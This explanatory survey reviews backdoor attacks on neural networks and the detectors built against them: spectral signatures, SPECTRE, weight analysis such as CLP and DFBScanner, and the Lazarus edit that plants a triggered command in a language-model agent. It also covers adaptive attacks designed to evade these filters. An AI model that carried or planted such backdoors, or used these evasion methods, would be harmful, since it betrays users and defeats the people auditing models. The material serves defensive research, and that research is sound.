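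A small group of poisoned examples may not produce a visible split but can still change the direction in which a class varies most. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this direction to score each example. Let R(xᵢ) be the features of example *i* and R̄ the average over its class. The method subtracts R̄ from all the features and finds *v*, the direction of length 1 along which the centred features vary most. In linear algebra, *v* is the top right singular vector of the matrix of centred features. The score of example *i* is its squared projection on *v*,

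τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples a class could contain, deletes 1.5 times that many of the highest-ranked examples from every class, and retrains the network.

Suppose a class has ten examples with two features each, and two of the examples are poisoned:

| Examples | Features | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | (1, 4), (1, 6) | (−2, −1), (−2, 1) | 4 |
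| Two clean | (3, 4), (3, 6) | (0, −1), (0, 1) | 0 |
| Two clean | (2, 2), (2, 8) | (−1, −3), (−1, 3) | 1 |
| Two clean | (2, 5), (2, 5) | (−1, 0), (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Two poisoned | (7, 4), (7, 6) | (4, −1), (4, 1) | 16 |

The average is (3, 5). After centring, the squared values add up to 44 for the first feature and 24 for the second, and the two features are uncorrelated. The direction *v* is therefore (1, 0), and each score is the square of the first centred value. A defender who expects at most two poisoned examples deletes the three highest-scoring examples, which removes both poisoned examples and one clean one.

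With a weaker trigger, the poisoned examples might lie at (4, 4) and (4, 6). The sum of squares for the first feature then drops to 10.4, while the sum for the second stays at 24, so *v* becomes (0, 1). The clean examples at (2, 2) and (2, 8) now score 9 and the poisoned ones score only 1, so the method would delete those two clean examples first.

Tran and colleagues proved that the two groups separate if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction and ε is the poisoned share of the class. This condition becomes much harder to meet as the attacker uses less poison. The averages must be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and about 24σ apart at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the groups in the table's example separate with a squared distance of 25, while the condition would require 82.5.

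Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In one experiment with 500 poisoned images and "bird" as the target class, the Trojan succeeded on 89.8% of triggered images. The method removed all but seven of the poisoned images. After retraining, the Trojan succeeded on 1.5% of triggered images, close to the 1.2% that a network trained on clean data classified as birds. The same calculation on raw pixels could not find the poison, so the defender needs the trained network's features.

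Deleting examples from every class removes many clean images. When Qi and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, it deleted 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 4.5% of the training set. A NeurIPS reviewer (2018) also objected that the experiments did not show whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm. The example with the weaker trigger shows how they can. A class may contain rare but legitimate images that the model needs for training.

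Researchers still build on the method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code. The attacks the paper examines reached a 100% success rate on these models with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### SPECTRE, SCAn and Beatrix

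SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for the natural spread of a class before it scores the examples. It estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics that a few outliers cannot distort much, and then rescales the features so that this variation is equal in all directions. In the example with the weaker trigger, dividing by the clean examples' variance raises the first feature's sum of squares to 20.8 and reduces the second's to 8.7. The poisoned examples then score 5.1, more than any clean one. This calculation uses the true clean variance, which SPECTRE has to estimate. SPECTRE also discards far fewer clean images, because it deletes examples only from the class that looks most suspicious.

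SCAn, by Tang and colleagues (2021), assumes that images vary around their class average in much the same way in every class. It estimates this shared variation and tests whether a class's images fit two groups much better than one. This helps detect Trojans that respond to the trigger only on images from one source class, whose poisoned examples are harder to separate with ordinary clustering.

Beatrix, presented by Ma and colleagues in 2023, uses Gram matrices rather than the features themselves. These matrices record how strongly pairs of features occur together. Beatrix learns the usual pattern for each class from clean examples and flags inputs that deviate from it. This helps because a poisoned example can combine individually ordinary features in an unusual way.

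### Attacks that suppress the separation

Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent" activation clustering if the attacker could only poison data. Other researchers hid Trojans from clustering by controlling the whole training process, which let them directly penalise separation between the activations of clean and poisoned inputs. Qi and colleagues later showed that an attacker can hide a Trojan from clustering by poisoning the data alone.

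Their two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, weaken the link between trigger and label, so the network has to weigh the trigger together with the rest of the picture. Varying the faint triggers used in training scatters the poisoned examples among the clean ones, and a stronger trigger when the attack is carried out makes up for much of the weakened link.

Qi and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images each, or 0.3% of the training set. The detector columns give the percentage of these images that each method removed:

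| Attack | Success before filtering | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.47 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.26 |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 0.0 | 63.5 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 0.39 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.11 |

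The SPECTRE column is the strongest evidence that the adaptive attacks work. SPECTRE removed more than 96% of the poison from each of six ordinary attacks while discarding only 0.2% of the clean images. After SPECTRE filtered the data and Qi and colleagues retrained the network, Adap-Patch still succeeded on 94.8% of triggered images and Adap-Blend on 69.0%. The zeros for activation clustering and SCAn are weaker evidence, because both methods also missed all of the poisoned images from the ordinary Blend attack, which do form a separate group.

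The attacks reduce the separation without eliminating it. When Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples labeled as poisoned or clean, it still found a difference between the two groups, although a much smaller one than for ordinary attacks. A defender does not have those labels, but a better detector might be able to use the remaining difference.

Results on other networks and datasets varied more. On VGG-16, another image classifier, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the Adap-Blend images and 53.3% of the Adap-Patch images. On a dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE found none of the poison from either adaptive attack, but it also found none from three of the four ordinary attacks, so its failure there can't be attributed to the adaptive design.

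The attacks evaded these four filters but not every defence. A repair procedure based on Neural Cleanse reduced Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but barely affected Adap-Blend. STRIP caught 99.9% of inputs with the Adap-Patch trigger.

### The cost in reliability

Weakening the link between the trigger and the target label makes a Trojan harder to detect but also less reliable. As Qi and colleagues weakened this link further in Adap-Blend, the share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to zero, while attack success fell from 89.0% to 74.1%. Weakening it beyond that point did not help against SPECTRE and eventually lowered attack success to 56.5%. For Adap-Patch, using fainter triggers during the attack cut STRIP's detection rate to 35%, but only 59.7% of those triggers worked.

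Both attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled images rose to about 1,000. Qi and colleagues explain that a pattern repeated so often stands out statistically, no matter how its labels vary.

Tajalli and colleagues re-ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 for their 2026 measurement study. With 5% of the training set poisoned, Adap-Patch succeeded 30.1% of the time and Adap-Blend 53.9%. With 0.3% poisoned, close to the amount Qi and colleagues had used, the rates were 92.2% and 87.9%. The low rates at 5% therefore do not show that the original results were wrong. Poisoning more data strengthens most attacks, but here it may also give the model more evidence that the trigger does not determine the label.

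At 0.3%, Adap-Patch was also unreliable on other datasets. It succeeded on 3.0% of triggered images on CIFAR-100 and on less than 1% on Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette. Adap-Blend did better, at about 82% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and 54.4% on Imagenette. Tajalli and colleagues trained each of these networks once, so some of the variation may be chance.

A failed attack also looks stealthy in the features, because a network that doesn't respond to the trigger represents a picture in much the same way with or without it. In the re-run, Adap-Patch had nearly the same silhouette score on CIFAR-10 (0.050), where it succeeded on 92.2% of triggered images, as on CIFAR-100 (0.058), where it almost always failed.

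### Detectors that do not need two clusters

Separation can be weak even when the attacker has not tried to suppress it. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, plotted the features of several Trojaned networks. The Blend attack produced separate groups in a ResNet18 but not in a GoogLeNet, and BppAttack also produced them in one architecture but not in another. Each result comes from a single model judged from a plot, but the results suggest that separation depends on the network as well as the attack.

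BARBIE, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, scans a finished model and needs no training data. It computes a "relative competition score" from the later layers to measure how strongly some internal representations dominate others in determining the output. Trojaned and clean models can differ in this score even if their examples do not form separate clusters. Zhang and colleagues designed the score to withstand adaptive attacks on latent separability and tested it against such attacks. However, the method is slow, taking more than five hours for a model with 200 classes, according to Yu and colleagues.

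Their own detector, DFBScanner, examines only the last layer, which computes a score for each class *i* from the features f(x),

zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ,

where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant. For the Trojan to work, a triggered input must give the target class the highest score. If the trigger changes the features a lot, training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights in the direction of the change. If the trigger changes them only slightly, training may adjust individual weights or raise the constant instead. A Trojan that leaves no separate cluster may therefore still leave unusual values in the last layer.

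In tests on more than 5,000 Trojaned models, DFBScanner detected 97.17%. It raised false alarms on 0.95% of clean models and took about a millisecond per model. Yu and colleagues chose its indicators partly by how well they worked in different scenarios, so its accuracy could be lower on unfamiliar attacks. The tests covered 20 kinds of trigger, but a high average detection rate across many attacks is weaker evidence of how well DFBScanner would detect Trojans from an attacker who knows which layer it examines.

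### Open problems

Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who only poisons data can make poisoned and clean features completely indistinguishable. Their attacks come close enough to defeat four detectors, but the attacks need a moderate amount of poisoned data and sometimes fail to implant a working Trojan. Repeating them with several random seeds at each poisoning rate would show how often an attack achieves a high success rate while keeping poisoned and clean features only weakly separated.

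Qi and colleagues ask designers to test new detectors against their adaptive attacks. Those tests would be more informative if they also included clean datasets with rare subgroups and natural Trojans, which can resemble poison in the features. Researchers still need a reliable way to estimate how much poison a dataset contains, because a filter that deletes a fixed number of examples will leave poisoned ones behind if the estimate is too low and remove legitimate data if it is too high.

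## Trojans hidden in the weights and the detectors that inspect parameters

Filtering by internal features requires the training set, but someone who downloads a finished model gets only the weights. If the model has a Trojan, its weights contain whatever it uses to recognise the trigger, so weight analysis looks for the Trojan there without running the model.

### Channels that react too strongly

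Most image classifiers in this research are convolutional networks. Each layer has dozens or hundreds of channels, and each channel applies its own small set of weights across the picture to detect one pattern. The trigger has to override the rest of the picture, so training may make a few channels respond very strongly to it.

The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly a function can amplify a change in its input. For channel *k*, it is the smallest number Lₖ for which

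‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖ ≤ Lₖ · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs to the layer. The exact value is hard to compute. CLP, a pruning defence that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore estimates an upper bound from the weights alone:

Bₖ = (|γₖ| / sₖ) · σₘₐₓ(Wₖ).

Here Wₖ is the channel's weights arranged as a matrix, and σₘₐₓ is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. The fraction accounts for batch normalisation, which divides the channel's output by its standard deviation sₖ and multiplies it by a learned factor γₖ.

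CLP removes any channel whose bound is far above the average for its layer. If a layer has 64 channels, one with a bound of 5 and the rest with a bound of 1, the mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.50. A cut-off three standard deviations above the mean is then 2.55, so CLP removes the outlier. If the same extra amplification is split evenly among eight channels, giving each a bound of 1.5, the mean stays at 1.06 and the cut-off falls to 1.56, so CLP removes nothing.

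A high bound does not show that a channel has anything to do with a trigger. Trigger-activated change measures that connection directly:

TACⱼ = average over x of ‖aⱼ(T(x)) − aⱼ(x)‖,

where aⱼ(x) is the output of channel *j* for image *x*, and *T* adds the trigger. Computing it requires the trigger, so a defender cannot use it to scan a download.

### Spreading a Trojan out or packing it into one channel

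Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers rarely test attacks against defences that inspect parameters. Their attack, Grond, limits overly sensitive channels during training, so that many channels share the response to the trigger. DFBA instead puts the whole Trojan into one channel per layer.

Tajalli and colleagues measured both, along with eight other attacks. They also devised a combined measure, which divides a channel's trigger-activated change by the same quantity in a clean network and multiplies the result by the channel's bound. The division removes the change that any network would show simply because the trigger alters the picture. The table lists results for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned in every attack except DFBA, which poisons no data:

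| Network | Attack success | Highest channel bound | Highest trigger-activated change | Combined measure, averaged over channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 6.09 | – | – |
| BadNets | 100% | 6.59 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 6.49 | 3.05 | 3.68 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 6.33 | 10.7 | 9.30 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 9.42 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 7.37 | 6.23 | 2.15 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 3.60 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
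| DFBA | 100% | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

DFBA is easy to see in the highest bound, which was roughly three to five times that of the clean network on the four datasets. The highest bounds for BadNets, Blend and WaNet were within 10% of the clean network's. These differences are uninformative, because retraining the same attack with a different random seed typically changed the highest bound by about 17%. CLP's task is somewhat easier than these figures suggest, since it compares a channel only with others in the same layer. Tajalli and colleagues note that CLP still defeats many attacks that are well hidden in the input or the features.

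Grond's highest bound on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette was about 40% below the clean network's, so a defender could in principle treat low values as suspicious too. But on Tiny ImageNet, Grond's bound was 4.33 and the clean network's was 4.19, so neither a high nor a low cut-off would have caught it. Grond's success rate was lower outside CIFAR-10, between 59% and 76% on the other three datasets, although its use of correct labels may partly explain this. Two of Grond's designers, Xu and Stjepan Picek, also co-wrote the measurement study, so an independent replication would be useful.

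The combined measure ranks DFBA below BadNets and BppAttack because it averages over all the channels in the last convolutional layer, where a single extreme channel has little effect. An average can therefore miss a Trojan concentrated in a few channels, although a maximum can miss one that many channels share. But the combined measure ranked four attacks in the same order for all five random seeds, whereas the order by highest bound was essentially random.

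### Training a classifier on other models

CLP applies a hand-written rule. Another approach is to train a classifier on entire models, some clean and some Trojaned, to tell them apart.

In Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xiaojun Xu and colleagues published in 2021, the defender trains many small models for the same task and plants randomly chosen Trojans in some of them. The defender then runs the same set of inputs through every model, joins each model's outputs into one list of numbers, and trains a classifier to distinguish the lists of clean models from those of Trojaned models. The training also adjusts the inputs to make the outputs more informative. MNTD examines outputs, so it is not strictly weight analysis, but a classifier can learn from weights in the same way.

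Raw weights are awkward to learn from because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x), where φ acts on each neuron separately, any reordering *P* of the hidden neurons gives

(W₂Pᵀ) φ(PW₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x).

The two networks compute the same function, but their weights are arranged differently. A layer of 512 neurons can be ordered in 512! ways, a number with more than 1,100 digits, so a classifier that treats each order as a new case can never be trained on enough examples.

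*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes methods for detecting Trojans from a network's weights when the order of its neurons can vary. A team at the International Computer Science Institute used statistics that do not depend on this order, such as a layer's average or largest weight. SRI International trained a network end to end to find its own features that stay the same when neurons are reordered. Another method used a linear classifier, which only adds up its inputs multiplied by fixed coefficients, so an analyst can check which inputs decided the result.

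All these classifiers need reference models because a weight's normal range depends on the architecture, the training data and the random starting point. In tests by Yu and colleagues, BARBIE, the detector that scores competition between internal representations, detected 88% of Trojaned models but also flagged 59% of clean ones. They suggest that the clean models, which they had trained from scratch with different seeds, were too diverse for the boundary BARBIE had learned. BARBIE is a rival to their own detector, but they did recalibrate the rival methods for their benchmark.

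Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets. It was much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the Trojan's traces were no longer statistically significant. To see how this can happen, suppose a Trojan shifts some statistic of seven neurons by ten standard deviations each. The layer's average then moves by 3.1 standard errors in a layer of 512 neurons, which a test can detect, but by only 0.6 in a layer of 12,000, which is well within ordinary variation.

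The seven neurons would still stand out individually, since the most extreme of 12,000 normally distributed values usually lies about four standard deviations from the mean. But clean networks can contain extreme neurons too, and measuring how often requires more reference models, which take a lot of compute to train for large networks. An MNTD-style training set would require many separate language models, some deliberately Trojaned.

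### Reading only the last layer

DFBScanner, Yu and colleagues' own detector, reduces the problem by reading only the last layer. The unusual values it looks for there build up during training. For a triggered image with features *f*, one training step changes the target class's weights and constant as follows:

wₜ ← wₜ + η(1 − pₜ)f and bₜ ← bₜ + η(1 − pₜ),

where η is the step size and pₜ is the probability the network currently gives the target class. At first pₜ is small for these images, so the steps are large. If the features cannot be negative, as in many image networks, the steps also raise the target's average weight.

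An earlier detector called DQ uses only the average weight. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it detected every Trojaned GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 but only 15% of the Trojaned models for handwritten digits, and 64% of Trojaned models overall. DFBScanner instead computes up to 62 indicators for each class, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the constant. It combines some of these into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If they differ enough, it reports a Trojan and identifies the class with the highest score as the target.

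DFBScanner's headline detection and false alarm rates come from a subset of 1,200 Trojaned and 210 clean models. On the main set of 4,320 Trojaned and 382 clean models, the detection rate was almost unchanged, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.95% to 4.19%, and was 7.14% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The default poisoning rate was 10%, so the last layer learned from far more triggered images than it would at 0.3%, which is enough for some attacks.

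DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues call data-free, needs no images but does depend on a set of reference models. They used 160 clean and 864 Trojaned models to choose its indicators and thresholds. The most accurate version uses indicators specific to each combination of architecture and dataset. A defender would have to train new reference models before scanning an unfamiliar architecture.

### Lazarus: a few edited neurons in a language model

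An attacker who can write to a model's files may be able to insert a Trojan without training the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) demonstrates this for agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Its method, Lazarus, edits fewer than ten "dormant" neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions, and leaves all other weights unchanged. In one model with eight billion parameters, it edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test contexts that contained the trigger and in none that didn't. These rates come from recorded sessions, so they do not measure how often a live agent would complete the attack.

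Ordinary tests would probably miss such an edit. A larger edited model completed 37 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, while the original completed 41. Each task was attempted only once, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

A defender with the original weights can compare the two versions neuron by neuron:

cₙ = ‖wₙ′ − wₙ‖,

where wₙ and wₙ′ are neuron *n*'s weights before and after. If the supplier claims not to have changed the model, any value above zero is a warning, and a file checksum would reveal it just as well. If the supplier says it has fine-tuned the model, most values will be above zero, but fine-tuning changes weights broadly while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the paper's authors, said that reliable detection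 requires this comparison. He added that no scan can prove a model safe, and cryptographers have indeed constructed weight changes that no efficient test can find under stated assumptions.

The comparison only helps if the original is genuine and clean. If an employee alters the weights before release, outsiders have no clean version to compare against. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origin, but they point out that a signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, not whether it is safe.

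Their detection experiments tested the harder case, in which the defender does not have the original model. They used 114 models they had edited and 103 public models they had not. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra (from OpenAI) and Claude Opus 5.5 (from Anthropic) each inspected one model at a time for up to two hours, without reference weights. Another experiment used a small statistical classifier based on five features of the last feed-forward layer, such as unusually large weights in a single neuron.

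| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Test models (edited / clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 114 / 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 114 / 103 |
| Five weight features | 91.4% | 9.7% | 35 / 31 |

Of the three, only the audits by language models need no reference set. Astra rarely raised a false alarm, but it declined to decide on all the remaining clean models, so it cleared none. Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the 103 clean models, but it also cleared 47 edited ones.

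The feature-based classifier can inspect a model without access to its original, but Zeng and colleagues trained it on other edited and clean models. It falsely flagged three of 31 clean models, so the true false alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The detection rate may also be too high, because all 114 edited models are derived from three base models and a random split puts close variants of the test models in the training set.

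Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, raised a similar concern in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He complained that Microsoft had recommended audits by AI agents without giving operational detection rates, false alarm rates or costs. His complaint is fair about everyday use but too strong if applied to the research as a whole, because the paper does contain the laboratory rates in the table. If a model-sharing site scanned 100,000 uploads and ten contained a Lazarus edit, the feature-based classifier would find about nine of them and flag about 9,700 clean models. Astra would find about seven and flag about 970 clean models, but the audits could take up to 200,000 hours of running time.

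Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the classifier only on the kind of edits they had studied, and call for tests on other kinds.

### Measuring parameters in transformers

Trigger-activated change and the bound on a channel's amplification were both designed for convolutional channels. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, are instead built from attention heads and feed-forward neurons. Tajalli and colleagues therefore could not report either measure for ViT-Small, a transformer that classifies images. DFBScanner avoids this problem for image classifiers because vision transformers also end in an ordinary classification layer. It would not help with Lazarus, which leaves the output layer unchanged.

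For feed-forward neurons, an equivalent of the channel bound already seems within reach. In the design Zeng and colleagues describe, neuron *n* receives a vector *h* and adds aₙ(h) · dₙ to the model's running representation of the text, with

aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h) and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The lists gₙ and uₙ are the neuron's input weights, and dₙ is its output weights. Since silu(z) is never larger in size than z, the neuron's contribution obeys

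‖aₙ(h) dₙ‖ ≤ ‖gₙ‖ · ‖uₙ‖ · ‖dₙ‖ · ‖h‖².

The model normalises *h* beforehand, which keeps the length of *h* within a limited range. The product of the three weight lengths therefore limits how large an effect one neuron can have, much as Bₖ does for a channel.

One of the five features in the Lazarus experiments is the logarithm of this product, compared with the other neurons in the layer. Used alone, it flagged 29 of the 35 edited test models but also 14 of the 31 clean ones, so neurons with extreme products are common in clean language models. Adding features based on the direction of the weights reduced the false alarms to three, which suggests that size alone doesn't reliably distinguish edited models from clean ones.

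Researchers have fewer tools for analyzing the other parts of a transformer. Attention multiplies parts of the input together, so how strongly a head amplifies a change depends on the rest of the text as well as on the head's weights. Trigger-activated change is also harder to measure for text than for images. A patch leaves an image the same size, but an inserted phrase moves every later word, so researchers would have to agree on which positions in the clean and triggered texts to compare.

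Researchers could improve the tests without waiting for these definitions. They could train the existing classifier on edits to two of the three base models and test it on the third, which would show whether it recognises the edit or only the models it has seen. They could also run it on many more clean fine-tuned and merged models, since these make up much of what users download and their weights vary for legitimate reasons.

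## Whether hiding a Trojan in one place exposes it in another

Attackers have learned to hide Trojans in the input, in the features and in the weights, but most attack papers test how well the Trojan is hidden in only one of these places. Making a trigger invisible may leave the network with unusual weights, and spreading a Trojan thinly across the weights may require a conspicuous trigger. If hiding a Trojan in one place always exposes it in another, a defender who checks several places will eventually find signs of it.

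### Stealth and footprints

Tajalli and colleagues define latent stealthiness as how hard it is to tell a Trojaned model from a clean one under all relevant inspections. Nobody can observe this directly, because no finite set of tests covers everything a defender might try. Researchers can only measure footprints as evidence of stealth, and each footprint depends on where they look and what they compute.

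An attack may therefore evade a detector but still leave a trace, if the detector looks in the wrong place or its threshold is too high. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran eight attacks against twelve defences on a common platform. The table shows some of their results. The first three detectors scan a finished model, and an index above 2 suggests a Trojan. STRIP screens inputs, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean ones.

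| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS | Triggered inputs caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 | 7% |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.88 | 91% |
| IMC | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 | 99% |

IMC optimises the trigger and the model together. It stayed below the detection thresholds of Neural Cleanse and its extension TABOR, but STRIP caught nearly all of its triggered inputs. The reverse was true of BadNets. STRIP detects triggers that still dominate a picture after the picture is mixed with others, and IMC's joint optimisation seems to produce such triggers.

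Two other scanners in the same tests gave an index below 2 for every attack. IMC's low scores on those two can't be used to judge its stealth, because both scanners also missed the plain BadNets patch.

### Ten attacks measured in three places

Tajalli and colleagues computed 16 measures for each of 76 Trojaned ResNet18 networks. Ten measures describe the change to the image, three the features and three the weights. The networks cover ten attacks and four image datasets. Nine of the attacks appear at two poisoning rates on each dataset, which gives 72 networks. The tenth attack, DFBA, poisons no data and adds one network per dataset.

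To combine measures with different units, the researchers converted them to percentiles within each dataset, with 0 for the smallest footprint. These are the averages for each attack:

| Attack | Input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
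| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST (style filter) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights, which is where each attack's designers tried to hide it. But BppAttack has the second-largest footprint in the weights, and Narcissus has the largest in the input and the second-smallest in the weights.

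*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), the paper that introduced Grond, offers an explanation for part of this pattern. An invisible trigger gives the network little to recognise, so a successful attack needs more influential features, which can stand out more than those of a visible patch. The two papers share authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

The pattern has exceptions. DFST, which restyles the whole picture, has a large footprint in both the input and the features, so a Trojan that is conspicuous in one place is not necessarily hidden in another. Grond's footprint is below the midpoint in all three places.

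Because a failed Trojan also leaves a small footprint, Tajalli and colleagues repeated the comparison without the 15 networks whose attack success rate was below 60%, and again without the 25 below 80%. The same three attacks came first each time, and none came first in more than one place. But the stricter filter left only one of the eight networks for Adap-Patch and one for Grond.

After each attack was retrained 14 more times on CIFAR-10, all 15 Grond networks and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch networks reached at least 80% success. Adap-Patch's silhouette score, which measures how clearly poisoned and clean examples separate, ranged from 0.02 to 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 comparison networks was 0.37. Grond's highest channel bound ranged from 3.44 to 4.60, compared with at least 6.04 in the comparison networks.

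The small footprints are therefore not a fluke of one training run, but the 28 networks covered only BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack. In the main measurements, Narcissus had a silhouette score of −0.007 on CIFAR-10 at 0.3% poisoning and succeeded 98.9% of the time. That score comes from a different run of the plotting method, so it is not strictly comparable, but it makes Adap-Patch's lead in the features less certain.

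### How to read the correlations

To find out whether the measures agree, Tajalli and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For example, BppAttack, WaNet, Grond and Narcissus rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the table's input column, from smallest to largest footprint. They rank 4, 3, 1 and 2 in the weights column. The squared differences are 9, 1, 4 and 4, which sum to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

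The study's own figures average the correlations over all pairs of measures. The first column of figures averages the results from separate datasets, and the second treats all 76 networks as one sample:

| Measures compared | Within datasets | All networks together (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Features with features | +0.61 | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
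| Weights with weights | +0.50 | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Input with features | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
| Input with weights | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Features with weights | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

The correlation of −0.09 means that an attack's footprint in the input is almost no guide to its footprint in the features. The −0.28 is a weak tendency for attacks with smaller footprints in the input to have larger ones in the weights. A single pair of measures with that correlation would share only about 8% of their variation in rank. The +0.42 is a moderate tendency for footprints in the features and weights to increase together, which works against an attacker who makes no effort to hide the Trojan in either place.

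The intervals come from resampling whole attacks, because networks with the same Trojan attack are not independent. The interval for input and weights includes zero, but the average correlation within a place exceeds the average between places by 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. The evidence is therefore stronger that measures from different places disagree than that they move in opposite directions.

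The way the researchers defined one measure may also account for part of the negative correlation. The clearest relation across places is between the ℓ1 distance and the TAC–UCLC Product (TUP), with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. TUP, their combined measure for the weights, divides a channel's trigger-activated change by the clean network's response and multiplies the result by the channel's bound. The division corrects for the size of the trigger, but it can also hide a Trojan's effect.

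Suppose a Trojan adds 10 units of response to a channel with a bound of 3. If a faint trigger moves the same channel in a clean network by 2 units, TUP is (12/2) × 3 = 18. If a heavy trigger moves it by 12, TUP is (22/12) × 3 = 5.5, although the Trojan's contribution is the same. Heavy triggers will therefore tend to make a Trojan seem less detectable in the weights. The measures still disagree without TUP and two other derived measures, but the gap between the averages falls from 0.50 to 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52.

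### Poisoned examples that form several groups

Measures of the same place can disagree too. The silhouette score treats all poisoned examples as one group. With WaNet, the poisoned examples instead form several groups, one for each class they came from. Tajalli and colleagues introduced the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) for such cases. It compares each group P with the clean examples B of the target class:

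(S(B) + S(P)) / M(B, P),

where S is a group's average distance from its own centre and M is the distance between the two centres. CDBI is the average over all the source classes. If the clean group has a spread of 2 and the poisoned group a spread of 1, centres 6 apart give 0.5, and centres 1.5 apart give 2. A higher value means more overlap and so a smaller footprint.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, WaNet appears stealthier than Blend by the silhouette score (0.382 against 0.473, where lower is stealthier) but less stealthy by CDBI (0.641 against 0.738, where higher is stealthier). Splitting the poisoned samples into scattered groups lowers the silhouette score even if each group remains separate from the target class.

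CDBI usually agrees with the silhouette score, with a correlation of about 0.89 across all networks. But CDBI depends on t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions without preserving distances. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attack rankings from t-SNE drawings had a correlation of only about 0.5 with rankings from the original features. Tajalli and colleagues therefore recommend CDBI only for comparing attacks within the same drawing.

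### Whether detectors pick up the footprint they target

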